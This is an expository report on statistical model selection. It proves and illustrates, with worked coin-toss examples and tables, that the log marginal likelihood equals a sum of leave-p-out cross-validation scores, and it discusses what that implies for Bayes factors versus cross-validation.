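# Marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation: the exact identity and what it implies for choosing models

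## What the marginal likelihood and cross-validation measure

Cross-validation scores a statistical model on data held back from its training. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible size of held-out set, even though the marginal likelihood seems to use only the training data.

The marginal likelihood and cross-validation are both tools for model selection, choosing among candidate explanations of the same data, such as a straight line or a curve, or a drug with some effect or none. Closeness of fit alone cannot settle the choice. A model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit more closely because it fits the noise as well as the pattern, which makes its predictions worse. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, call it the fundamental law of model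 selection that any assessment of predictive performance must penalize fit for complexity. Cross-validation does this by testing each model on data points it was not trained on. The marginal likelihood, a Bayesian quantity, does it by averaging the likelihood over the model's prior.

### Prior, likelihood and marginal likelihood

A Bayesian model has two parts. The likelihood, $p(D\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the data $D$ for a given value of the parameters $\theta$. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a probability distribution that states which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes's theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters once the data are in:

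$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, or Bayesian evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it as the probability of generating the data set from parameters drawn at random from the prior. For continuous measurements, it is a probability density. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, points out that people who fit a single model commonly ignore this constant because it does not affect which parameter values are plausible. It matters when there are two models to compare.

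Take a coin whose probability of heads, $\theta$, is unknown, with a uniform prior: every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A particular sequence with $M$ heads and $N$ tails has likelihood $\theta^M(1-\theta)^N$, and the integral of that expression, worked out in LessWrong's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a wiki page, is $M!\,N!/(M+N+1)!$. For the sequence head, head, tail the marginal likelihood is therefore

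$$\int_0^1\theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}.$$

Dividing the likelihood by 1/12 gives the posterior, $12\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$, which peaks at $\theta=2/3$.

The posterior leads to a forecast. The posterior predictive is the probability a model gives to a new observation after averaging over the posterior, so that every parameter value contributes in proportion to its remaining plausibility. For the coin the average comes out very simply:

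$$p(\text{next toss is heads}\mid D)=\frac{\text{heads}+1}{\text{tosses}+2}.$$

Before any toss the probability of heads is 1/2, and after head, head, tail it is 3/5, slightly closer to 1/2 than the observed frequency of 2/3. This is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces its history from Bayes, Price and Laplace to Venn and Keynes, who ridiculed it. Part of the problem was the uniform prior. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. LessWrong's objection is that even in Laplace's time "the sun always rises" deserved far more prior weight than an arbitrary frequency in the middle of the range.

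Now add a rival model, a coin that is exactly fair. It has no free parameter and gives every sequence of three tosses the probability 1/8. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, here $(1/8)/(1/12)=1.5$ in favour of the fair coin. Multiplying the prior odds between two models by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, so someone who began with even odds would end with a probability of 60% for the fair coin. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) finds little justification for even prior odds, especially when one model contains the other, as the unknown-bias model contains the fair coin. Many statisticians read the Bayes factor as the weight of evidence for a model, but Lavine and Schervish, whose criticism Mattei (2019) reports in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, hold that it measures only the change in the odds. A wildly implausible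 model can remain implausible even when the Bayes factor strongly favours it.

### Scoring predictions on held-out data

From here on, this report uses the log score to grade forecasts in cross-validation. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what then happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90% for heads scores −0.11 if heads comes up and −2.30 if tails does, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The rule goes back to I. J. Good in 1952. It is strictly proper, which means that forecasters maximize their expected score only by stating the probabilities they actually hold.

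The procedure itself is to split the data into a training set and a test set, fit the model to the training set, score its predictions on the test set, and repeat for other splits. In k-fold cross-validation the analyst cuts the data into $k$ parts and holds out each part once. Leave-p-out cross-validation goes through every possible test set of $p$ points out of $n$. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, write the leave-p-out score as

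$$S(p)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{p}}\sum_{\text{test sets of size }p}\;\frac1p\sum_{j\in\text{test set}}\log p(y_j\mid\text{training set}),$$

the average log score per held-out point. Here $p(y_j\mid\text{training set})$ is the posterior predictive, and the model predicts each held-out point separately from the same training set. The number of test sets grows fast. With 100 points there are 100 of them for $p=1$, 4,950 for $p=2$ and about $10^{29}$ for $p=50$, which is why practitioners usually fall back on k-fold.

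Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) is the case $p=1$, where the model predicts each point from all the others. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (2019) describes the score as how strongly one would believe in one datum, on average, after observing the rest and assuming the model is true. For head, head, tail, holding out either head leaves one head and one tail, so the unknown-bias model gives heads a probability of 2/4. Holding out the tail leaves two heads, so the model gives tails a probability of 1/4. The model's LOO score is $(\log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac14)/3\approx-0.92$, compared with $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$ for the fair coin.

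Both criteria favour the fair coin, but by different amounts. Gronau and Wagenmakers describe the pseudo-Bayes factor, which replaces each marginal likelihood in the Bayes factor with the product of the leave-one-out predictive probabilities. For these three tosses the products are 1/8 and 1/16, so the pseudo-Bayes factor is 2, compared with a Bayes factor of 1.5.

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the expected log score of the posterior predictive on new data, with the model trained on all $n$ points, as Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues explain in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018). It uses the observed points in place of future ones, so the estimate is only as good as that substitution, and the group insists that nobody should read a leave-one-out score without its uncertainty. Cross-validation also trains on fewer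 points than the analyst has. According to *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), it relies on inference from the subset being close to inference from the full data, which is usually but not always true. The gap is normally tiny when one point is left out of thousands, but not when one is left out of three, as in the coin example.

### Why averaging over the prior penalises flexible models

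At its best setting, $\theta=2/3$, the unknown-bias model gives head, head, tail a likelihood of $4/27\approx0.148$, above the fair coin's 0.125. Its marginal likelihood is lower than the fair coin's because it averages the likelihood over all values of $\theta$, including those near 0 or 1, where the sequence is very unlikely.

The penalty also shows up in the probabilities each model gives to the eight possible sequences of three tosses, which must sum to 1. The fair-coin model gives each sequence 1/8. The unknown-bias model gives 1/4 each to three heads and three tails, and 1/12 to each of the other six. Three heads would therefore have favored the unknown-bias model by 2 to 1. But giving more probability to three heads and three tails leaves less for the mixed sequences, and the observed sequence was mixed, so the data favor the fair coin.

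*Bayesian model choice*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, uses dice to show the same effect at a larger scale. A computer picks either a 10-sided or a million-sided die at random, rolls it, and reports a 5. Almost everyone will rightly conclude that it rolled the 10-sided die, which had a 1/10 probability of showing a 5, compared with one in a million for the other die. A 5 is no rarer than any other result on the million-sided die, but that die puts nearly all its probability on numbers above 10.

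MacKay compares two rules that both produce the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 exactly. One is "add 4", a case of "add some whole number". The other computes each number from the previous one, $x$, as $-x^3/11+9x^2/11+23/11$, a case of "apply a cubic with fractional coefficients". MacKay lets the starting number and the added number be any integers from −50 to 50, so only one of the $101^2$ possible pairs fits, and the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. For the cubic, he allows each coefficient a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, and the marginal likelihood falls to $2.5\times10^{-12}$. The odds are about forty million to one for the arithmetic rule, even with equal prior probabilities for the two theories. He grants that the exact figure depends on the ranges he chose, but maintains that the direction does not, because the cubic always has more settings to divide its probability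 among.

He summarises the mechanism by writing the marginal likelihood as roughly the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters times an "Occam factor", a number below one. With a single parameter and a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, or the fraction of the originally plausible range that remains plausible after seeing the data. For the coin, the average likelihood is 9/16 of the maximum, a mild penalty because three tosses hardly narrow the range.

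The penalty in the marginal likelihood depends on how thinly a model, including its prior, spreads its probability over the data sets that might have occurred, not on how many parameters it has. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning" after comparing four models on a problem small enough to list every possible data set. Nine positions on a three-by-three grid each carry one of two labels, which makes $2^9=512$ labellings. One model has no parameters and gives every labelling probability 1/512. The other three are versions of logistic regression (a standard classifier that draws a straight boundary) with one, two and three weights. Where the labels depended only on horizontal position, the one-weight model had the highest marginal likelihood, as Occam's razor suggests. For a labelling that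 no straight boundary could separate well, the model with no parameters had the highest. It spreads its probability as widely as possible, and in that sense it is the most complex of the four. They add that a different zero-parameter model, one that put 1/8 on each of eight chosen labellings, would have a higher marginal likelihood than all the others on those eight.

### Three aims of model selection

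Harold Jeffreys developed Bayesian model comparison with Dorothy Wrinch in papers from 1919 onwards and set it out in his *Theory of Probability* (1939) as an alternative to classical significance tests. In his 1991 thesis, David MacKay brought it to machine learning, using the marginal likelihood to design small neural networks and set their hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Cross-validation with Bayesian predictions developed separately. The pseudo-Bayes factor goes back to 1979, when Seymour Geisser and William Eddy compared models by their predictions of left-out observations. These researchers were not all asking the same question, and much of the later disagreement over the two criteria comes from confusing three different questions.

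One aim is to find the true model, which assumes that one of the candidates generated the data. Statisticians call this situation M-closed. In an M-open situation, the truth is not on the list and every candidate is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the real process. A method that serves this aim should become certain of the true model as data accumulate. Gronau and Wagenmakers have this aim in mind when they consider a general law, such as "all ravens are black", and a run of observations that all conform to it. They want the data to favour the law at any sample size, and the support to rise with each confirming case and grow without limit. Vehtari and colleagues reply that real problems are almost always M-open. Mattei also thinks it usually unrealistic to assume that the truth is on the list, but makes an exception for parts of physics, such as the choice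 between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation.

Testing a prior hypothesis is a different task, and it does not require any candidate to be true. It means finding which candidate, fixed in advance together with its prior, gave the observed data the highest probability. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* describes this as the mostly accepted view of Bayesian testing, which compares fits and does not primarily seek the true model. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate it with the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers in the early twentieth century attributed to an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a flaw in Newton's law. General relativity allowed almost no orbit other than the one observed, and Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991 that its marginal likelihood was significantly higher than those of the rival explanations. Their comparison did not tune relativity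 to the orbit before evaluating it. Because the prior is part of the hypothesis, changing the prior should change the answer, so Lotfi and colleagues do not consider that sensitivity a defect.

The remaining aim is to predict new data, which depends on the posterior, the model after training. A vague prior can give a poor marginal likelihood because its early predictions are bad, yet still lead to an excellent posterior once a few observations have corrected it. This is Lotfi and colleagues' central reason for not treating the marginal likelihood as a measure of how well a trained model will generalise. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a study of models for reconstructing evolutionary trees, similarly concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for selecting the best-approximating model and that cross-validation, particularly leave-one-out, is more suitable.

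The coin example shows how much the aims can differ. Suppose 100 tosses give 50 heads. The Bayes factor favours the fair coin over the unknown-bias model by about 8 to 1, which is fairly clear evidence for anyone testing whether the coin is fair. Someone who only wants to bet on toss 101 has no reason to prefer either model, because the unknown-bias model also gives heads a probability of exactly a half (51/102), and the leave-one-out scores of the two models differ by only about 0.01 per toss. Vehtari and colleagues would, if anything, keep the larger model, provided it has passed its checks, because its forecasts include the remaining uncertainty about the bias. Gronau and Wagenmakers, by contrast, want to be able to say that the coin is fair.

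## Proof that the marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores

The proof is short and uses the rule for conditional probability. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. Coin tosses are exchangeable, but daily temperatures are not, because today's temperature depends on yesterday's.

### Predicting the data one point at a time

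The probability that two tosses come up head and then tail is the probability of the head times the probability of the tail given the head. Repeating that step through $n$ observations gives the chain rule, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1}).$$

Here $y_{1:i-1}$ stands for the first $i-1$ observations. For $i=1$ it is empty, so the opening term is a forecast from the prior alone.

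Each term is the log score of a posterior predictive. Writing out the average over the posterior, for a model whose observations are independent at any fixed $\theta$, shows why:

$$\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y_{1:i-1})\,d\theta=\frac{\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p(y_{1:i-1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{p(y_{1:i-1})}=\frac{p(y_{1:i})}{p(y_{1:i-1})}.$$

Each one-step forecast is therefore the marginal likelihood of the data including the new point divided by the marginal likelihood of the data before it. In the product of these ratios, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only $p(y_{1:n})$.

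The unknown-bias coin model from the previous section, with its uniform prior, gives a marginal likelihood of 1/2 to the sequence "head", 1/3 to "head, head" and 1/12 to "head, head, tail". The probabilities it assigns to the three tosses, each given the tosses before it, are therefore 1/2, (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and (1/12)/(1/3) = 1/4, and their product is 1/12.

Mattei dates the use of this factorisation at least to A. P. Dawid's "prequential" (predictive sequential) analysis of 1984. Under this factorisation, the log marginal likelihood is the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each observation in turn, updating after each one. This interpretation does not require any model to be true. The forecaster trains on no points, then one, then two, and so on, whereas a leave-one-out forecaster always trains on $n-1$. The forecasts also depend on an arbitrary ordering of the observations,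 which seems odd when the data have no order.

### The table of orderings

Fong and Holmes (2020), in *On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation*, the journal version of their 2019 preprint, deal with the order by using every order at once. Their Proposition 2 is

$$\log p(y_{1:n})=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S(p),$$

where $S(p)$ is the leave-p-out score defined in the previous section.

The proof uses a table with one row for each of the $n!$ orderings of the data and one column for each position. Each cell contains the log probability that the model gives to the point in that position after training on the points to its left.

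By the chain rule, the entries in each row sum to the log marginal likelihood of the data in that row's order. Exchangeability makes this sum the same for every order, so each of the $n!$ rows sums to $\log p(y_{1:n})$. The average of the row sums equals the sum of the column averages, so the column averages also add up to $\log p(y_{1:n})$.

The average of column $i$ is the leave-p-out score $S(p)$ with $p=n-i+1$. Each cell in the column holds the log score of one point, predicted from the $i-1$ points to its left. Reordering those points does not change the prediction, and neither does reordering the points to the right. The cell therefore depends only on which of the $\binom{n}{i-1}$ possible training sets is used and which of the $n-i+1$ remaining points comes next. Each such combination fills exactly $(i-1)!\,(n-i)!$ rows, so all combinations have equal weight in the column average.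 The first column gives $S(n)$, where the model has no training data, and the last gives $S(1)$, the leave-one-out score.

The full table below gives the probabilities for the coin data, where H₁ and H₂ are the two heads and T is the tail. The bottom row gives the averages of the log probabilities.

| Order | No training data | One training point | Two training points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
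| H₁ H₂ T | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| H₂ H₁ T | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| H₁ T H₂ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| H₂ T H₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| T H₁ H₂ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| T H₂ H₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Average log | −0.6931 | −0.8676 | −0.9242 | −2.4849 |

The column averages agree with the cross-validation scores computed directly from their definition. For leave-2-out, training on either head gives the other head probability 2/3 and the tail 1/3, for an average log score of −0.7520. Training on the tail gives each head probability 1/3, for an average of −1.0986. The mean over the three training sets is −0.8676. The leave-3-out score is $\log\tfrac12=-0.6931$, and the leave-1-out score is −0.9242, from the previous section. The three scores add up to −2.4849, which is $\log(1/12)$.

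The log marginal likelihood is three times the average of the three leave-p-out scores, and the leave-one-out score is only one of them. Multiplying the leave-one-out score alone by three, to put it on the scale of the whole data set, gives −2.7726, or $\log(1/16)$, which is not the log marginal likelihood.

The same sum breaks down a comparison between models by training size. The fair coin scores −0.6931 at every training size, for a total of −2.0794, or $\log(1/8)$. This total is 0.4055 higher than the unknown-bias model's, and the difference is the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 1.5. Leave-3-out contributes nothing to the difference because both models assign probability one half. Leave-2-out contributes about 0.174 and leave-one-out about 0.231.

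### Why so many test sets reduce to one integral

A data set of $n$ points has $2^n-1$ possible test sets, one for each non-empty subset of the points. Three tosses give seven: three single tosses, three pairs and the whole set. A hundred tosses give about $1.3\times10^{30}$. The marginal likelihood covers all of these test sets with one integral over the prior, even though cross-validating on each one separately looks infeasible.

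This is because every row of the table has the same total, so one row gives the average over all $n!$ rows. Within that row, the intermediate marginal likelihoods cancel, leaving the integral for the complete data set. The individual columns don't simplify this way. Computing $S(50)$ exactly for 100 points still requires about $10^{29}$ training sets, unless the model has some special structure, so the sum can be easy to compute even when its terms are infeasible to compute. The integral can still be hard, since most models, unlike the coin, have no formula for it.

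Each test-set size $p$ contributes one score to the sum, however many test sets of that size exist, so individual test sets are not weighted equally. With 100 points, the single test set that contains all of them, where the model predicts from its prior alone, has the same weight as all of the roughly $10^{29}$ test sets of fifty points combined.

### Leave-one-out scores of every subset

P. G. L. Porta Mana found the identity independently in 2019, by a route that starts from leave-one-out, and remarked that it did not seem to appear in the literature. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* begins by splitting off a single point. Write $y_{-i}$ for the data without point $i$. Then

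$$p(y_{1:n})=p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\;p(y_{-i}),$$

and this holds for each of the $n$ choices of $i$. Multiply the $n$ versions together, take the $n$th root and then the logarithm:

$$\log p(y_{1:n})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_{-i}).$$

The left-hand average is the leave-one-out score. The right-hand average is over the log marginal likelihoods of the $n$ data sets that lack one point. Each of these splits in the same way, into its own leave-one-out score and the average log marginal likelihood of the sets with one point fewer. The recursion ends when no data remain. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum, over subset sizes $k$ from 1 to $n$, of the leave-one-out score averaged over all subsets of $k$ points.

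For the coin, the full set has a leave-one-out score of −0.9242. Among the three pairs, head-head scores −0.4055, because each head has predicted probability 2/3 given the other, and the two head-tail pairs score −1.0986 each, so the average is −0.8676. The single tosses score −0.6931. These numbers necessarily match the bottom row of the table, because predicting one member of a $k$-point subset from the other $k-1$ is the same as training on $k-1$ points and testing on one of those left out.

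Porta Mana also regroups the sum by observation, scoring the prediction of each point from every subset of the other points, averaging the scores within each subset size, and adding the averages. The mean of these totals over all points is again the log marginal likelihood. For the coin, the tail's total is $\log\tfrac12+\log\tfrac13+\log\tfrac14=-3.178$ and each head's is −2.138, so the mean over the three flips is −2.4849. This form is useful because it assigns each observation a share of the result, and here the only tail has the largest share.

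Researchers disagree about what the identity implies for choosing models. Porta Mana sees it as a reason to prefer the marginal likelihood to any single cross-validation score, because the marginal likelihood tests a hypothesis against the data "locally, globally, and on all intermediate scales". Fong and Holmes agree that a fixed $p$ gives only a snapshot of a model's performance, but they doubt that an analyst should want all the terms, especially those in which the model predicts with little or no training data. The disagreement stems from the difference between testing a prior hypothesis and predicting new data.

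### Leave-one-out as a difference of marginal likelihoods

Rearranging Porta Mana's opening step gives the most direct link between the two criteria. The summed leave-one-out score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=n\log p(y_{1:n})-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_{-i}).$$

The marginal likelihood of the coin data is 1/6 without one of the heads and 1/3 without the tail. So the right-hand side is $3\log\tfrac1{12}-2\log\tfrac16-\log\tfrac13=-7.4547+4.6821=-2.7726$, as before.

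The formula shows why the marginal likelihood of the full data set is not enough to compute the leave-one-out score. The score is made of the differences between the log marginal likelihood of the full set and that of each set with one point missing, so computing it takes $n+1$ marginal likelihoods.

For two models, the same subtraction turns Bayes factors into the pseudo-Bayes factor, the ratio of leave-one-out products that came to 2 in the previous section. With all three tosses the Bayes factor for the fair coin is 1.5. Without one of the heads it is also 1.5. Without the tail, the two remaining heads favour the unknown-bias model and the Bayes factor drops to 0.75. The pseudo-Bayes factor is the product of the three changes:

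$$\frac{1.5}{1.5}\times\frac{1.5}{1.5}\times\frac{1.5}{0.75}=2.$$

Each factor in the pseudo-Bayes factor is the change in the Bayes factor when one observation arrives last. The Bayes factor compares how well the two models have predicted all $n$ observations, and the pseudo-Bayes factor measures how fast that comparison is changing at the end. A model can be far behind overall and still gain with every new observation, in which case the two criteria rank the models differently.

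The subtraction also cancels any constant factor shared by all the marginal likelihoods. If an analyst makes an already vague prior ten times wider, and the data determine the parameter well even with one point missing, every marginal likelihood in the formula falls by a factor of about ten. In the leave-one-out sum, the $n$ factors of ten on the left of the subtraction cancel the $n$ on the right, so the score barely changes, whereas the marginal likelihood of the full data is about ten times smaller.

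### Stopping the sum early

An analyst does not have to use all $n$ terms. The cumulative cross-validation score is the sum of the leave-p-out scores from $p=1$ to some limit $P$, which leaves out the predictions that use fewer than $n-P$ training points. Fong and Holmes propose it as a replacement for the marginal likelihood, with $P$ between half and nine-tenths of the data as a reasonable default.

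The table shows what this partial sum is. Keep the last $P$ columns. In any one row, the chain rule says that the remaining cells add up to the log probability of the last $P$ points, taken together, given the $n-P$ points before them. Rows with the same training set have the same total, so averaging over all the rows amounts to averaging over the $\binom nP$ ways of splitting the data:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P}S(p)=\frac{1}{\binom nP}\sum_{\text{splits}}\log p(\text{held-out }P\text{ points}\mid\text{other }n-P\text{ points}).$$

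The quantity inside the sum is the log of a conditional marginal likelihood, the joint probability of part of the data given the rest. It has the same form as an ordinary marginal likelihood, except that the posterior after the training points replaces the prior. Lotfi and colleagues define it for one fixed order by dropping the first $m-1$ terms of the chain rule, and note that the result depends on the order. They therefore average over orders. With $m=n-P+1$, that average is exactly the cumulative cross-validation score. Averaging over all $n!$ orders takes too much computation, so they use a few random ones, and suggest that one order may be enough when both parts of the data set are large.

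In the supplement to the preprint, Fong and Holmes prove the result differently. They show by induction that the discarded terms, from $p=P+1$ to $n$, add up to the average log marginal likelihood of all training sets of size $n-P$. Subtracting that average from the full log marginal likelihood leaves the partial sum. Setting $P=1$ gives the leave-one-out formula above and setting $P=n$ gives Proposition 2, so changing $P$ moves between the two criteria.

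In the coin example, $P=2$ gives $-0.8676-0.9242=-1.7918$, which is $\log(1/6)$. This matches a direct calculation, since whichever toss the model trains on, the other two together have probability $(1/12)/(1/2)=1/6$.

James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced a related idea, the intrinsic Bayes factor, in 1996 for models with improper priors, which do not integrate to one and so leave the marginal likelihood defined only up to an arbitrary constant. They used a minimal part of the data to turn the prior into a proper distribution and compared the models on the rest. Fong and Holmes's score has the same form as the logarithm of the geometric version of this factor, but they have a different motive and allow a much longer training phase.

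### Joint and separate predictions

In each leave-p-out score on the left side of the last formula, the model uses the same training set to predict each held-out point separately, whereas on the right side it predicts all $P$ points jointly.

After one head, the unknown-bias model gives the next toss a probability of 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. If the next two tosses are a head and then a tail, the product of these separate predictions is $2/3\times1/3=2/9$. The joint probability is $2/3\times1/4=1/6$, because the prediction for the tail is also conditioned on the second head. A tail followed by a head has the same joint probability, $1/3\times1/2=1/6$.

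The gap arises because both tosses come from the same coin, whose bias is unknown, so a head on the next toss makes a head on the one after it more likely. The model's joint prediction gives probability 2/3 to two matching results (1/2 for two heads and 1/6 for two tails). Multiplying the separate predictions gives only 5/9.

Machine learning researchers have also studied this difference. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) points out that cross-entropy loss, the negative of the average log score, typically evaluates only predictions of single points, and extends it to joint predictions of any number $\tau$ of points. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022) relates the loss on separate predictions to how well a model will do once its training is over, and the joint loss to how well it adapts while data keep arriving. For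 a particular sample, the chain rule turns the joint loss into a sum of one-step losses.

Lotfi and colleagues identify this as the difference between the conditional marginal likelihood and standard cross-validation. The partial-sum result gives the exact difference. With $P$ points held out and scores averaged over all splits, scoring the points separately gives $P\times S(P)$. Scoring them jointly gives $S(1)+S(2)+\dots+S(P)$, because the model is updated on each test point before predicting the next. For the coin with $P=2$, the separate score is −1.7352 and the joint score is −1.7918. The two scores are close whenever another $P$ points would hardly change the model's predictions, as with a well-trained model and a small test set. They can be far apart when training has barely begun.

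The identity fails if the joint score of the held-out points replaces the mean of their separate scores. Mattei restates Proposition 2 as the expected log probability of a random validation set given the rest of the data, with the size of the set drawn uniformly from 1 to $n$. For the coin, the joint scores are −0.9242, −1.7918 and −2.4849 for one, two and three held-out tosses. Their average is −1.7336, but the log marginal likelihood is −2.4849. The restatement works if we score each validation point separately given the rest, average the scores over the set, and multiply the expected value by $n$.

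### The area under the learning curve

The predictive learning curve plots the leave-p-out scores against the number of training points, from 0 to $n-1$. Each score is the average log score of the next point after training on that many points. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of all $n$ scores, the leave-one-out score is the last one, and a cumulative cross-validation score is the sum of the last $P$.

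Learning curves generally rise, but the coin's falls, from −0.69 to −0.87 to −0.92. The unknown-bias model first gives heads a probability of one half, which happens to be a good forecast for a mixed sequence, and then shifts its predictions too far towards the outcomes it has trained on.

In the example of 100 tosses with 50 heads, the area between the two models' curves is about 2.08, which is the log Bayes factor for the fair coin. The first toss adds nothing to it, because both models give heads a probability of one half. Averaged over all orders, the first ten tosses add about 0.57, more than a quarter of the total. The hundredth adds only 0.01, and this gap at the endpoint is all that leave-one-out measures.

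Fong and Holmes plot such curves for 100 points scattered around a straight line, and compare a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With very few training points the constant scores best, since the other two overfit. The straight line, which is the true model, soon overtakes it, and the quadratic eventually does too. The gap between the quadratic and the straight line then narrows, because the quadratic's extra coefficient does less harm as data accumulate. At the right-hand edge, which gives the leave-one-out score, the two are almost equal. They take this as a sign that leave-one-out penalises complexity too little. Their plot omits the score for zero training points because it is so much lower than the others.

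This picture has led people to equate the marginal likelihood with speed of learning. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics (2022)*, a doctoral thesis, treats the area under a model's learning curve as a measure of training speed and presents it as a principled route to Bayesian model selection. The link between that area and the marginal likelihood follows from the chain rule. A 2020 paper by Lyle and others makes a stronger claim, that models which train faster will have a higher marginal likelihood. It defines training speed by the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this claim holds only if all the models' learning curves start at the same height.

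Suppose a model with a very vague prior has a log score of −10 on its first point and −1 on each of the next nineteen, while a second model scores −1.3 on all twenty. The first model predicts better after a single observation, and leave-one-out cross-validation favours it. But its total is −29 against −26, so the Bayes factor favours the second model by about 20 to 1. Ten more points at the same rates would bring the totals level, and after that the marginal likelihood would favour the first model too.

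## Which data and which scoring rules the identity covers

The proof of the identity uses exact Bayesian updating, the log score and exchangeability. With exact updating, the intermediate terms cancel when the one-step forecasts are multiplied. The log score turns that product into a sum, and exchangeability makes the sum the same for every ordering of the data.

The identity does not require exchangeability. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* derives it from the product rule alone, and Porta Mana remarks there that temporal ordering is "completely irrelevant", since a joint probability does not depend on the order of the statements. Each observation only has to keep its label, such as a date, an input value or a group, when the analyst reshuffles the data. With labelled data, the harder question is whether the individual terms are predictions anyone would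 want to test.

### Judging a model by its successive forecasts

Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) set out the prequential approach, which judges a forecaster only by the accumulated score of successive forecasts. *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid's summary for a tutorial, describes data as "just one darned thing after another".

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) gives the weak form of the underlying principle, which says that an evaluation should use only the observed data and the numerical forecasts, not the algorithm behind them. Its example is a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. To check them, one counts how often it rained when the stated chance of rain was 30%, then does the same for the other percentages. The forecaster did very well. The check required no theory of the weather, so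 it needs neither a true model nor exchangeable data.

Dawid's framework is more general than the marginal likelihood, which covers only Bayesian updating and the log score. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the forecasts can also come from a single parameter estimate refitted at each step, and that the loss can be any function.

Unlike sequential forecasting, leave-one-out cross-validation uses data points to predict each other. With the data head, head, tail, it uses the tail to help predict each head and the heads to predict the tail. Dawid's tutorial summary calls the resulting optimism "indirect substitution bias" and recommends sequential forecasting even for data with no natural order. The log marginal likelihood avoids this bias, even though it includes the leave-one-out score, because no two points are used to predict each other in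 any one ordering.

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the prequential principle "rather vague" and more of a "meta-principle". *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) adds that well-calibrated forecasts need not come from any coherent joint distribution. Without a joint distribution there is no marginal likelihood, so the identity may not apply even when there is a prequential total.

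### Which scores give the same total in every order

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013), extended Bayesian updating to analysts who have no likelihood, only a loss function $\ell(\theta,y)$ for how badly the parameter value $\theta$ accounts for the observation $y$. Their posterior is

$$\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n})\propto \exp\Big\{-w\sum_i \ell(\theta,y_i)\Big\}\,\pi(\theta),$$

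where $w>0$ sets how quickly the data outweigh the prior. With $w=1$ and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, this is ordinary Bayes. The update gives the same posterior in whatever order the data arrive.

Fong and Holmes asked which scores have the same property. They score a new point by $\log\int g\{\ell(\theta,y)\}\,\pi(\theta\mid\text{past})\,d\theta$, where $g$ is a continuous decreasing function that turns a loss into a predictive score. They call $g$ coherent if the one-step scores always add up to the score of the whole data set, computed all at once from the prior with the losses summed. Their Proposition 1 is that the only useful coherent choice is $g(\ell)=\exp(-w\ell)$, with the same $w$ as in the update.

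The proof needs only two parameter values and two observations. Let the prior probability of the first parameter value be $\rho$, and let $\rho'$ be its probability after the first observation. The first observation has losses $a_0$ and $a_1$ under the two values, and the second has losses $b_0$ and $b_1$. Coherence then requires

$$\rho\,g(a_0+b_0)+(1-\rho)\,g(a_1+b_1)=\big[\rho\,g(a_0)+(1-\rho)\,g(a_1)\big]\,\big[\rho'\,g(b_0)+(1-\rho')\,g(b_1)\big].$$

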